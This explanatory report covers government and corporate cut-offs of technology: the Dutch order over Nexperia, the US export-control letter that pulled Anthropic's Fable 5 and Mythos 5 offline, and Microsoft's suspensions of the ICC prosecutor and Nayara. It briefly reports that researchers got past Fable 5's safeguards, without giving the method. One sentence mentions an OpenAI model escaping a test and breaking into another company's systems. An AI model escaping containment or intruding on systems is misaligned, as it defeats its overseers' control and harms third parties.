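The Dutch parliament passed the Goods Availability Act in 1952, and no minister had invoked it before 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The official gazette, Staatsblad, published the original text as *Wet van 10 Juli 1952 ter verzekering van het beschikbaar blijven* (1952). Parliament has amended the act several times since.

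Before issuing an order, a minister must judge that the order is necessary to keep goods available. In 1952 the law specified availability in a war, a threat of war or related extraordinary circumstances. The current wording, which an MP quoted in written questions in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, is "in preparation for emergencies", so the emergency need not have begun. The law leaves the judgement to the minister. The MP asked which emergency Karremans had in mind.

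The minister can then give an order to anyone who owns, holds or uses the goods in question. "Goods" include buildings and intangible property, so the law can cover patents as well as machines. Under the 1952 text he can order the holder to:

- leave a good as it is, where it is and in its present use unless he gives written permission for a change;
- make a change that he describes;
- stop consuming or processing a good without his permission;
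- keep it in working order.

An order can require action outside the Netherlands. To enforce it, the minister can appoint inspectors who may enter premises and read documents, and can reverse a breach at the offender's expense. The original penalty for a deliberate breach was up to two years in prison or a fine. The state must compensate holders for losses an order causes them.

Most of these powers are better suited to keeping things in place than to making a factory produce more or serve a particular customer first, which is the main use of the American Defense Production Act.

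Karremans wanted to keep Nexperia's knowledge and production capacity in Europe. On 18 September his ministry received the first reports that Zhang Xuezheng was moving money, technology and knowledge out of Nexperia to a foreign company that Zhang controlled and mostly owned. Karremans said there were also advanced plans to close or greatly shrink the European factories and research sites once enough had been moved. He decided in principle on 25 September to intervene and issued the order on 30 September. He wrote in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 14 October that he had found Zhang's conduct to be an acute threat to the company's continuity, and with it to knowledge and production capacity that European carmakers, electronics firms and defence companies needed.

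For up to a year, the order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or future as a European business. Wingtech described a stricter order, saying in Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit* that it prohibited Nexperia and 30 entities worldwide from changing anything about their assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year. Both descriptions can be right if the order banned all changes and the minister could permit harmless ones, which is how the Act normally works.

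The ministry kept the order secret until it leaked on 12 October. Karremans has since objected to the word "takeover". He says that the state became a supervisor with a veto, and that the order allowed and even required normal production and exports to continue. The state never ran the company or owned any of it, but a court did take control of Nexperia away from Wingtech that autumn.

### The court's separate measures

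On 1 October, the day after the minister's order, three senior Nexperia executives petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. They asked for an investigation and immediate measures. The Chamber provisionally suspended Zhang Xuezheng on 2 October, according to the minister's timeline. Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) dates the court's first decision to 1 October.

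After a further hearing, the Chamber ruled on 7 October that there were valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia was soundly managed under Zhang, as Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) reports. It suspended him for the length of the proceedings, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote, and placed all the shares except one under an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares through a holding company, Yuching, but no longer had voting control.

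The minister had used an emergency law to protect the country's supplies. The court acted under ordinary company law, and its aim was to protect the company. The state joined the case as an interested party and explained its order to the judges, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its later ruling, states that the minister's order played no role in the decision. This separation soon mattered because Karremans could withdraw his own order in a bargain with China but had no power over the court's.

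### The export block and the halt in wafers

On Saturday 4 October Chinese officials told the Dutch that an export control aimed at Nexperia would take effect that day. The control required a licence for every Nexperia product leaving China, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025), a set of parliamentary questions with the minister's answers. News reports generally called it a ban. The difference was small at first for customers waiting for chips, since nobody knew how to get a licence or how long it would take.

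Shortages followed within weeks. The economist Van Biesebroeck explains in an article from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, that carmakers usually have more than one chip supplier but often rely on one for any single model. A missing part worth a few cents can therefore stop an assembly line. Karremans told parliament that some customers had stopped production, without saying how many. Honda halted a plant in Mexico at the end of October and told investors in November that the chip shortage would cut its operating profit for the year by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion).

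In late October, Nexperia's head office imposed a second cut-off in the opposite direction when it stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant. It said the plant had broken the agreed payment terms, which the Chinese unit denied. The plant could keep working for a while on wafers in stock, but it would eventually have run out of wafers to package even if Beijing had lifted its export controls completely.

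Wingtech had already said on 30 October that any deal to restart exports had to include the return of Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's ousted CEO (Bloomberg, *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO*, 2025). The Dutch government could not meet this demand, because only the Enterprise Chamber could reinstate him.

On 1 November, after the truce between Trump and Xi, the White House announced that China would let Nexperia's exports resume. Companies could apply for exemptions from the export control. More than two weeks later, Karremans told parliament that his officials were still verifying reports of how this would work, which suggests that the Netherlands had played only a small part in settling the terms.

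The minister suspended his order on 19 November, but Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of knowledge or equipment between its sites. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the suspension a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill. In his letter, the minister also acknowledged that it would help the talks with Beijing.

China's block led Karremans to suspend the order after only seven weeks. But he gave up less than the suspension suggests, because the court had already removed the chief executive whose conduct had alarmed him and taken away Wingtech's votes. Both measures stayed in place, and he told parliament that they were one reason he felt able to suspend the order.

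Dutch politicians worried more about the planning than about the concession. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, an MP for the Volt party accepted that the government had needed to intervene, but compared the minister to a driver who had gone full throttle without updating his navigation. The MP asked whether the minister had properly assessed how China might react. Karremans answered a similar question in writing, saying that the government had considered various scenarios and had designed the order to leave normal production and exports alone. The order itself did leave them alone, but it did nothing to stop Beijing from interfering with them.

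### The opposing accounts

According to the Dutch government, one executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was stripping a European company for his own benefit. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) supports part of this account, citing unnamed people close to the dispute who said Zhang had planned to ship machines out of the German and British sites and transfer patents to China.

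Wingtech rejects all the allegations. It accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors and expropriating its legitimate investment, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. The Chinese government has criticised the Dutch intervention as an attempt to "decouple" Nexperia from its parent, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

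Critics in the Netherlands and China have also suspected American involvement, because the order came one day after the US ownership rule. Karremans says that American officials had no part in his decision and that earlier talks with Washington were mainly about Dutch worries over the rule. But according to court papers released in October 2025, American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government therefore knew when it acted that the Americans also objected to him, though the papers don't show that Washington asked for the order.

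The best independent evidence comes from the Enterprise Chamber, which ordered a full investigation on 11 February 2026, according to Sterling and Meijer's Reuters report, *Dutch court orders Nexperia investigation, upholds decisions including Chinese CEO suspension*. The judges found that a conflict of interest had been handled without due care. They also saw indications that Zhang Xuezheng had changed the company's strategy under the threat of upcoming sanctions without internal consultation, had restricted the powers of European managers and had announced their dismissal.

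This supports much of the government's account of what happened inside the company, but it is still provisional. The court will decide whether there was mismanagement only after its investigators report, and it has not ruled on whether the minister was right to intervene. Wingtech's word "expropriation" is too strong for the court's measures, which let Wingtech keep ownership of its shares. The word better fits a restructuring that the court-appointed managers later proposed and Wingtech refused, under which it would have kept the Chinese business but held only a minority stake in the rest.

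### Where the Dutch order stopped

The minister's order bound everyone within Dutch jurisdiction, including the directors in Nijmegen, and the patents held there could not lawfully leave without his consent. On paper, the order also covered the Chinese subsidiaries, if Wingtech's description is accurate. The Act allows orders to be carried out abroad, but Dutch inspectors cannot enter a plant in Dongguan, and Dutch prosecutors cannot easily punish its managers. The plant had to obey Chinese law, which now required a licence for what it shipped.

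Like the Dutch government, Beijing could stop production but could not run it alone. It could keep finished chips in Dongguan, but it had no way to make factories in Hamburg or Manchester send more wafers.

After October 2025 Nexperia itself split. The Enterprise Chamber described a rift between the company's Chinese divisions and its European and Southeast Asian ones, with severe disruption to production. A year later the head office could not get financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

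The Chinese half has been replacing its European wafers. In August 2026 its chief executive said that it had reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cut-off (Zhang, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, China Daily, 2026). By November the company claimed to have a local supply chain covering all its products, from design to testing, and said that delivery times for some components had fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 (*Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos*, ABC Color, 2026).

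These are the company's own claims, and it was still moving existing products to the new wafers. Carmakers also have to approve the new chips before using them. Even so, the trend is bad for the Dutch, because Karremans had acted to preserve a mutual dependence and the dispute gave the Chinese half a strong reason to stop depending on the European half. The European half still has plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, which operated normally throughout the dispute, but together they had handled at most about 30 per cent of shipments.

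No authority can bind both the Dutch and Chinese halves of Nexperia, so each side has gone to its own courts. On 3 November 2026 Nexperia announced a lawsuit in the Netherlands against Wingtech, its founder and two Chinese units. Wingtech says the claim is for $2 billion, partly over the building of a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech then disclosed that a court in Dongguan had barred six parties from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries. An Amsterdam court had already put Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech is also seeking up to $8 billion from the Dutch state in arbitration under an investment treaty, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. An award could make the intervention very expensive for the Netherlands, but it would not restart shipments between Hamburg and Dongguan.

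Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, was one of the three executives who had gone to court in October 2025. He told Reuters on 10 November 2026 that the two halves now operated independently but could still reunite, as Lianhe Zaobao's *安世半导体CEO：仍有可能与中国业务重新整合* (2026) reports. He said Wingtech should receive fair compensation if they separated for good. He thought European authorities would accept a reunion that posed no risk to Europe's economy. As Dongguan moves more products to Chinese wafers, the Chinese half has less reason to reunite.

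## The June 2026 order to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, and in less than five hours users everywhere lost the company's two newest models. By comparison, carmakers ran short of Nexperia's chips weeks after the Dutch minister signed his order. The Commerce Department sent its order in a private letter to Anthropic alone. According to Chavez, it was the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market.

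### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

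The government had not tried to stop the release. Officials had been able to use Anthropic's Mythos model for several weeks, and some worried about what it could do to critical infrastructure, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. But President Trump's executive order of 2 June had only set up voluntary testing of new models and gave the government no power to block one.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration heard about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of 12 June. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models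 down, citing a "national security threat" without details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's older models kept working.

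On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list of approved organisations included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted.

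The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international partners, though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

### How a letter can control an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually publishes its export rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company alone to get a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The letter is confidential and takes effect at once, with no public comment beforehand. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

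The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

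The regulation on military intelligence is an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners, most of whom have nothing to do with those countries, and Lutnick didn't say which intelligence uses he had in mind. The government could fairly answer that a company hosting a model online can't tell a Chinese intelligence officer from any other customer, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a hostile state might find useful.

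The hardest legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the deemed export rule, an export occurs only if the company "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees the weights or the code, and in 2016 the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

The government's best reply is that giving a foreign laboratory access to Fable 5 may amount to giving it some of the technology, if the laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of this practice, known as distillation. But Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can slowly work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why slow copying from a model's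 answers should count as a release if slow copying from object code doesn't.

That comparison helps only foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, the difficulty is the older American doctrine that using software remotely is not an export. Rozenshtein thinks this is why the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The same doubt applies to the November rule on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

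Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that might work better. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool could itself be an export. On this theory, the government could control the dangerous answers, but to ban the whole model it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also named the two models but didn't specify any kind of answer.

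A control on the weights would fit the law best, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so it would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein says these included researchers who might have been needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic might have had a defence, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. This defence looks weak, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none of them had a copy. Anthropic would also have found it awkward to argue both that use of the model spread the software widely enough to exempt it and that this use released nothing to the users.

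Lawmakers from both parties questioned the procedure as well as the law. In a letter of 18 June, four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They also asked what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, and what would persuade it to lift the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

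Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable 5 into its legal software, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had developers working from Canada, and it argued that no existing control covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. That left the legal questions open, so the government can send the same kind of letter again.

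### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not stop Americans from using either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a French student in Boston but not an American tourist in Paris. Many people also use a model through somebody else's software, so Anthropic could have checked every account holder's passport and still have served foreigners without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, warned that a company could breach the controls if an internal tool or an automated agent passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5. Because criminal penalties were possible, the safe course was to turn both models off.

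Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose. He gives no evidence for this, though American customers who lost a product had more influence in Washington than foreign customers did.

The partial return on 26 June shows how the government could have written a more workable order. The government approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation a user belonged to. Approving organisations was practical for Mythos 5, which had few customers, but would not have worked for a product used by the general public.

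### The government's account and Anthropic's

The administration says it sent the letter because Anthropic would not act. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model. He said the company refused and put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company's response had damaged the government's trust in it.

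A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only the demand to take the model down within 90 minutes. The source said the company never refused to fix anything and its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. An official said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. The source denied there was any retreat.

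The two accounts disagree about the phone calls but agree on the main events. Before using the law, the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic had not done so when the letter came. The accounts also differ on whether the danger justified the request.

Officials said the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos, but Anthropic said it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including competitors' models, could do everything the bypass had got Fable 5 to do. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This account of the researchers' views comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake.

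Outside opinion leaned towards Anthropic but didn't settle the matter. A group of cybersecurity experts urged the government to reverse the order, and at least one researcher who had seen Amazon's work described it as defensive research, according to Tech Policy Press. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* observes that a company can't easily call its model uniquely dangerous and also say that a way past its safeguards gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's claims are compatible, because it described Mythos 5 as dangerous and only what this one bypass let through as harmless. Whether it is right depends on technical evidence that neither side had fully published.

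### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the reported technique. The company says it works in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, went further than this repair. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to:

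- look for security risks proactively and address them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of serious bypasses, dedicate staff and a "significant" amount of compute to joint research, and work on a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this was not new, since the company had been letting government evaluators test its models for nearly two years.

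### Precaution, pressure or both

We cannot tell from the order's ending alone whether the government meant it as a precaution, to last until somebody repaired the fault, or as pressure, to last until the target conceded. The repair and the concession both came within the same two weeks in June.

The case for precaution is strong at the start. Officials had a report of a security fault in a model that anyone could use, and they could not undo the damage if a hostile state learned something from it. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's commentary from Centre Law Group, calls a fast and sweeping suspension the conservative move because it stops the possible export first and leaves the technical argument for later. The government then restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations that defend computer networks before it restored Fable 5 for everyone else,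 as one would expect if officials were worried about misuse.

How good a precaution the order was depends on the standard, and Tech Policy Press contrasts two. Under the first, a government controls a model only if the model adds to what an adversary could already do, and Anthropic's evidence about other models would be nearly decisive. Under the second, a government controls any model with a sensitive ability, because waiting for proof that the ability is new may mean waiting too long. Almost every leading model would qualify under the second standard. The government has never published which it uses.

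The administration applied the order only to foreigners because export law gave it power over them, and it had no general power to recall a model. The nationality rule is therefore weak evidence against a precautionary motive, even though it left American criminals free to try the bypass, which they could have used as easily as foreign ones.

The signs of pressure came later. Repairing a safeguard doesn't require promises about future models. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the order to congratulate himself on removing the company from the Pentagon. Anthropic also had strong reasons to give in. It had filed to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and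 Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown would be a concern during the share sale.

Still, by the end of June OpenAI had limited its own GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials wanted more control over powerful models in general and were not just pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. Most likely, the order began as a precaution and the government then used it to get a say over later releases. Officials would reply that they could not rely on Anthropic's safeguards unless they could also rely on how it responded to warnings, in which case some of the promises were part of fixing the original problem.

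Either way, the foreign users had no part in it. If the order was meant as pressure, the government was pressing Anthropic, its own domestic supplier, by cutting off users abroad. Nothing a ministry in London or Ottawa could have offered would have restored the service.

### What allies lost, and what they did

The order did less practical harm abroad than the alarm over it suggested. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan 2026) reports that British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. But Fable 5 had been out for three days, so hardly any hospital can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's previous best public model still worked. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more to the few who had it because, according to Axios, the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

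Politicians were frightened that Washington could do this to its allies without warning. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that AI capability was now the central question for national security and defence. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug whatever infrastructure they control. Many European reactions mentioned Mistral, the French developer that is the EU's best hope of a home-grown alternative, though its models lag behind the American ones. German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

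The order applied to Canadians, as Legion's developers found. It also applied to Indians, although India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains, only that February. The order also undercut the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American chips, software and models. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes this conflict. Customers choosing a package need to know how long its model will keep working, and American sellers could not give them a good answer that month.

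The G7 countries met at Evian in France the week after the order, and some of them reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel that would restore access for vetted allies and companies. Chavez reports that EU officials later made a similar request. He takes this as a sign that, at moments of danger, allies want dependable access to American AI more than they want independence from it. But a government may pursue both, asking for supply this year while it builds a replacement for the next decade.

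The EU had already begun work on the replacement. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission published a "technological sovereignty" package covering chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. Its two main proposals are a second Chips Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said one purpose was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

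The Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud and AI services into four assurance levels. The lowest requires the provider to keep its infrastructure in the EU. The highest requires the whole supply chain to be under control and free of interference by countries outside the EU. The middle levels set increasingly strict requirements on ownership and control. American providers could be shut out of them because they must obey American orders, though the Commission could still certify some non-European companies. Public bodies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work.

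These rules would not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments approved them. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, with the rest open to all suppliers. The package involves €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled who would pay. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

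Had the act been in force on 12 June, a European company offering Fable 5 from servers in Frankfurt would still have lost the model along with everyone else, because the order applied to the model regardless of who owned the servers. A service at the highest level would have kept running, but on a different and probably weaker model. The act can therefore keep a public service from shutting down, but it cannot by itself give Europe a replacement as good as the model it lost.

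### Whether Washington can bind itself

Chavez concludes from this that Europe is wrong to seek a solution in ownership, because a European owner cannot lift an American order. Only Washington can limit its own power to give such orders, so Chavez argues that allies should bargain for limits.

He proposes that the United States cut off a trusted ally only for listed reasons, such as diverting technology to banned users, stealing weights or a serious security breach. The government should normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, say which law it is using, and try lesser steps before a full cut-off. Hospitals and other essential services should keep running even during a full cut-off. When the concern is a model rather than a particular country, the government should choose the narrowest restriction that addresses it. American practice is far from this, since existing rules let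 the government revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice."

These rules would have made the June order harder to justify. No ally had done anything on the list, and excluding every foreigner was not the narrowest way to deal with a fault in one model's safeguards. But Chavez allows a faster track for real emergencies, and the administration would surely have said this was one. How much the rules would protect allies depends on who decides what counts as an emergency and whether anyone can review that decision quickly enough to matter.

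Chavez cites the United Arab Emirates as a working example. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed on security terms for their partnership, and the two governments later made a broader agreement with security standards, audits and joint oversight. Most of the later agreement protects American technology from diversion to others, but in return the Trump administration promised continued access to American chips as long as the Emirates keeps to the terms. Chavez would like the United States to offer close allies a similar bargain that also covers cloud services and models, first through the American AI Exports Program and eventually in law.

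The obvious objection to such a promise is that any president could revoke it. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Chavez concedes the point and notes that the power to cut off allies sits in permanent statutes, while any restraint on it is temporary. But he argues that a public and repeated promise would discourage a cut-off, because breaking it without good reason would make the government's other promises less credible.

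That answer is somewhat persuasive, but the Emirati promise is a weak test of it. Officials gave the assurance in the spring of 2026, and according to Holland & Knight, the November rule on remote access put the Emirates among the countries for which exporters need licences for advanced chips. The government may grant every application, but the "ironclad" supply still depends on its approval.

The United States once made a firmer commitment, when it promised in 2007 to build future GPS satellites without the feature for degrading the civilian signal. A later president would be unable to turn the feature on in those satellites. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be to give an ally its own copy of the weights and the chips to run them. That is much more than Chavez asks for, and it would raise every worry about theft and diversion that the Emirati agreement was written to calm.

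A statute is the more realistic hope, and Congress has shown interest in writing one, though not the one allies want. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two congressmen introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. One of them, Ted Lieu, had signed the June letter asking Lutnick for his evidence and criteria.

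## Microsoft's cut-offs of service to a court, a refiner and a military unit

The June 2026 order covered every foreigner who used two of Anthropic's models. A year earlier, Microsoft had taken part in three much narrower cut-offs. The prosecutor of an international court lost his email after the United States sanctioned him. An Indian oil refiner lost its office software after the European Union sanctioned it. An Israeli intelligence unit lost storage and AI services because Microsoft concluded that it had broken the company's rules. Only the Israeli case involved AI directly, but customers reach hosted models through the same kinds of accounts and can lose access in the same ways.

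### The prosecutor's mailbox

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions made it unlawful for American companies to do business with Khan. They did not cover the court itself, but Microsoft provided Khan's mailbox as part of its service to the court.

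Citing court staff, Quell (2025) reported for the Associated Press in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Khan had also lost the use of his bank accounts in Britain. According to a summary of her report in heise online's *Criminal Court*, the court's work had almost stopped, partly because suppliers such as Microsoft were holding back for fear of the American authorities.

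Microsoft told the Danish press that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, also told journalists that services had never been suspended, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft's statement and the AP report could both be true, since the court kept its service and Khan lost his. But the statement sounded like a denial, and the British government took it as one. Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked what the affair meant for the government's own use of Microsoft products, a minister answered that Microsoft had "strongly denied" blocking the account and that it would be inappropriate to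 comment further.

In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that it was the ICC's decision to end Khan's service, "not Microsoft's". When an MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanction, Milward answered "We did", but compared the court with Parliament, whose own digital service decides which members can use their email (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

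Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to The Register's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company repeated its 2025 statement that it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended services to it. Chavez writes that the correction came after reporting that Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose all service. If that is right, the court may well have closed the mailbox itself, but only because the whole institution would otherwise have lost email. Microsoft's statement doesn't confirm the warning, though such a warning would explain why the testimony needed correcting.

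A threat can therefore have the same effect as a cut-off and still let the supplier say that it never stopped serving anyone. Chavez gives a harsher example from banking. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a small Swiss bank that was appealing against a Swiss order revoking its licence. The day after the proposal, MBaer dropped the appeal and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never had to finalise the measure.

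The court responded by looking for other software, and in October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that it would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. Anyone may run open-source programs, so no American firm can cut off one official's access to them or threaten to cut off the whole court. The switch doesn't protect officials from losing their bank accounts, though, and Khan's loss of his was probably harder to work around than the loss of his email.

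### A refinery in Gujarat

Nayara Energy owns a refinery at Vadinar, on India's west coast, that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day, about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity according to S&P Global. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, holds 49.13 per cent of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the EU included Nayara in a new round of sanctions on Russia, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company within days.

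Nayara lost Outlook, Teams and its cloud tools. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports that Nayara also complained that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara’s digital tool access after EU sanctions* reports that staff switched to Rediff, an Indian email provider, but Rediff could not recover the messages and files stored with Microsoft.

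The refinery also had to cut its output that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners wanting to end their contracts because of the sanctions, rather than to Microsoft. Losing office software was a serious nuisance, but it didn't stop oil from moving as the loss of ships did.

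Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for a temporary order restoring its services. It argued that it had valid licences, that it was an Indian business and that Microsoft should have given notice. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes its complaint that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions. Nayara filed the petition under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court protect one side of a contract until arbitrators can hear the dispute, so the judge could at most have restored service until then.

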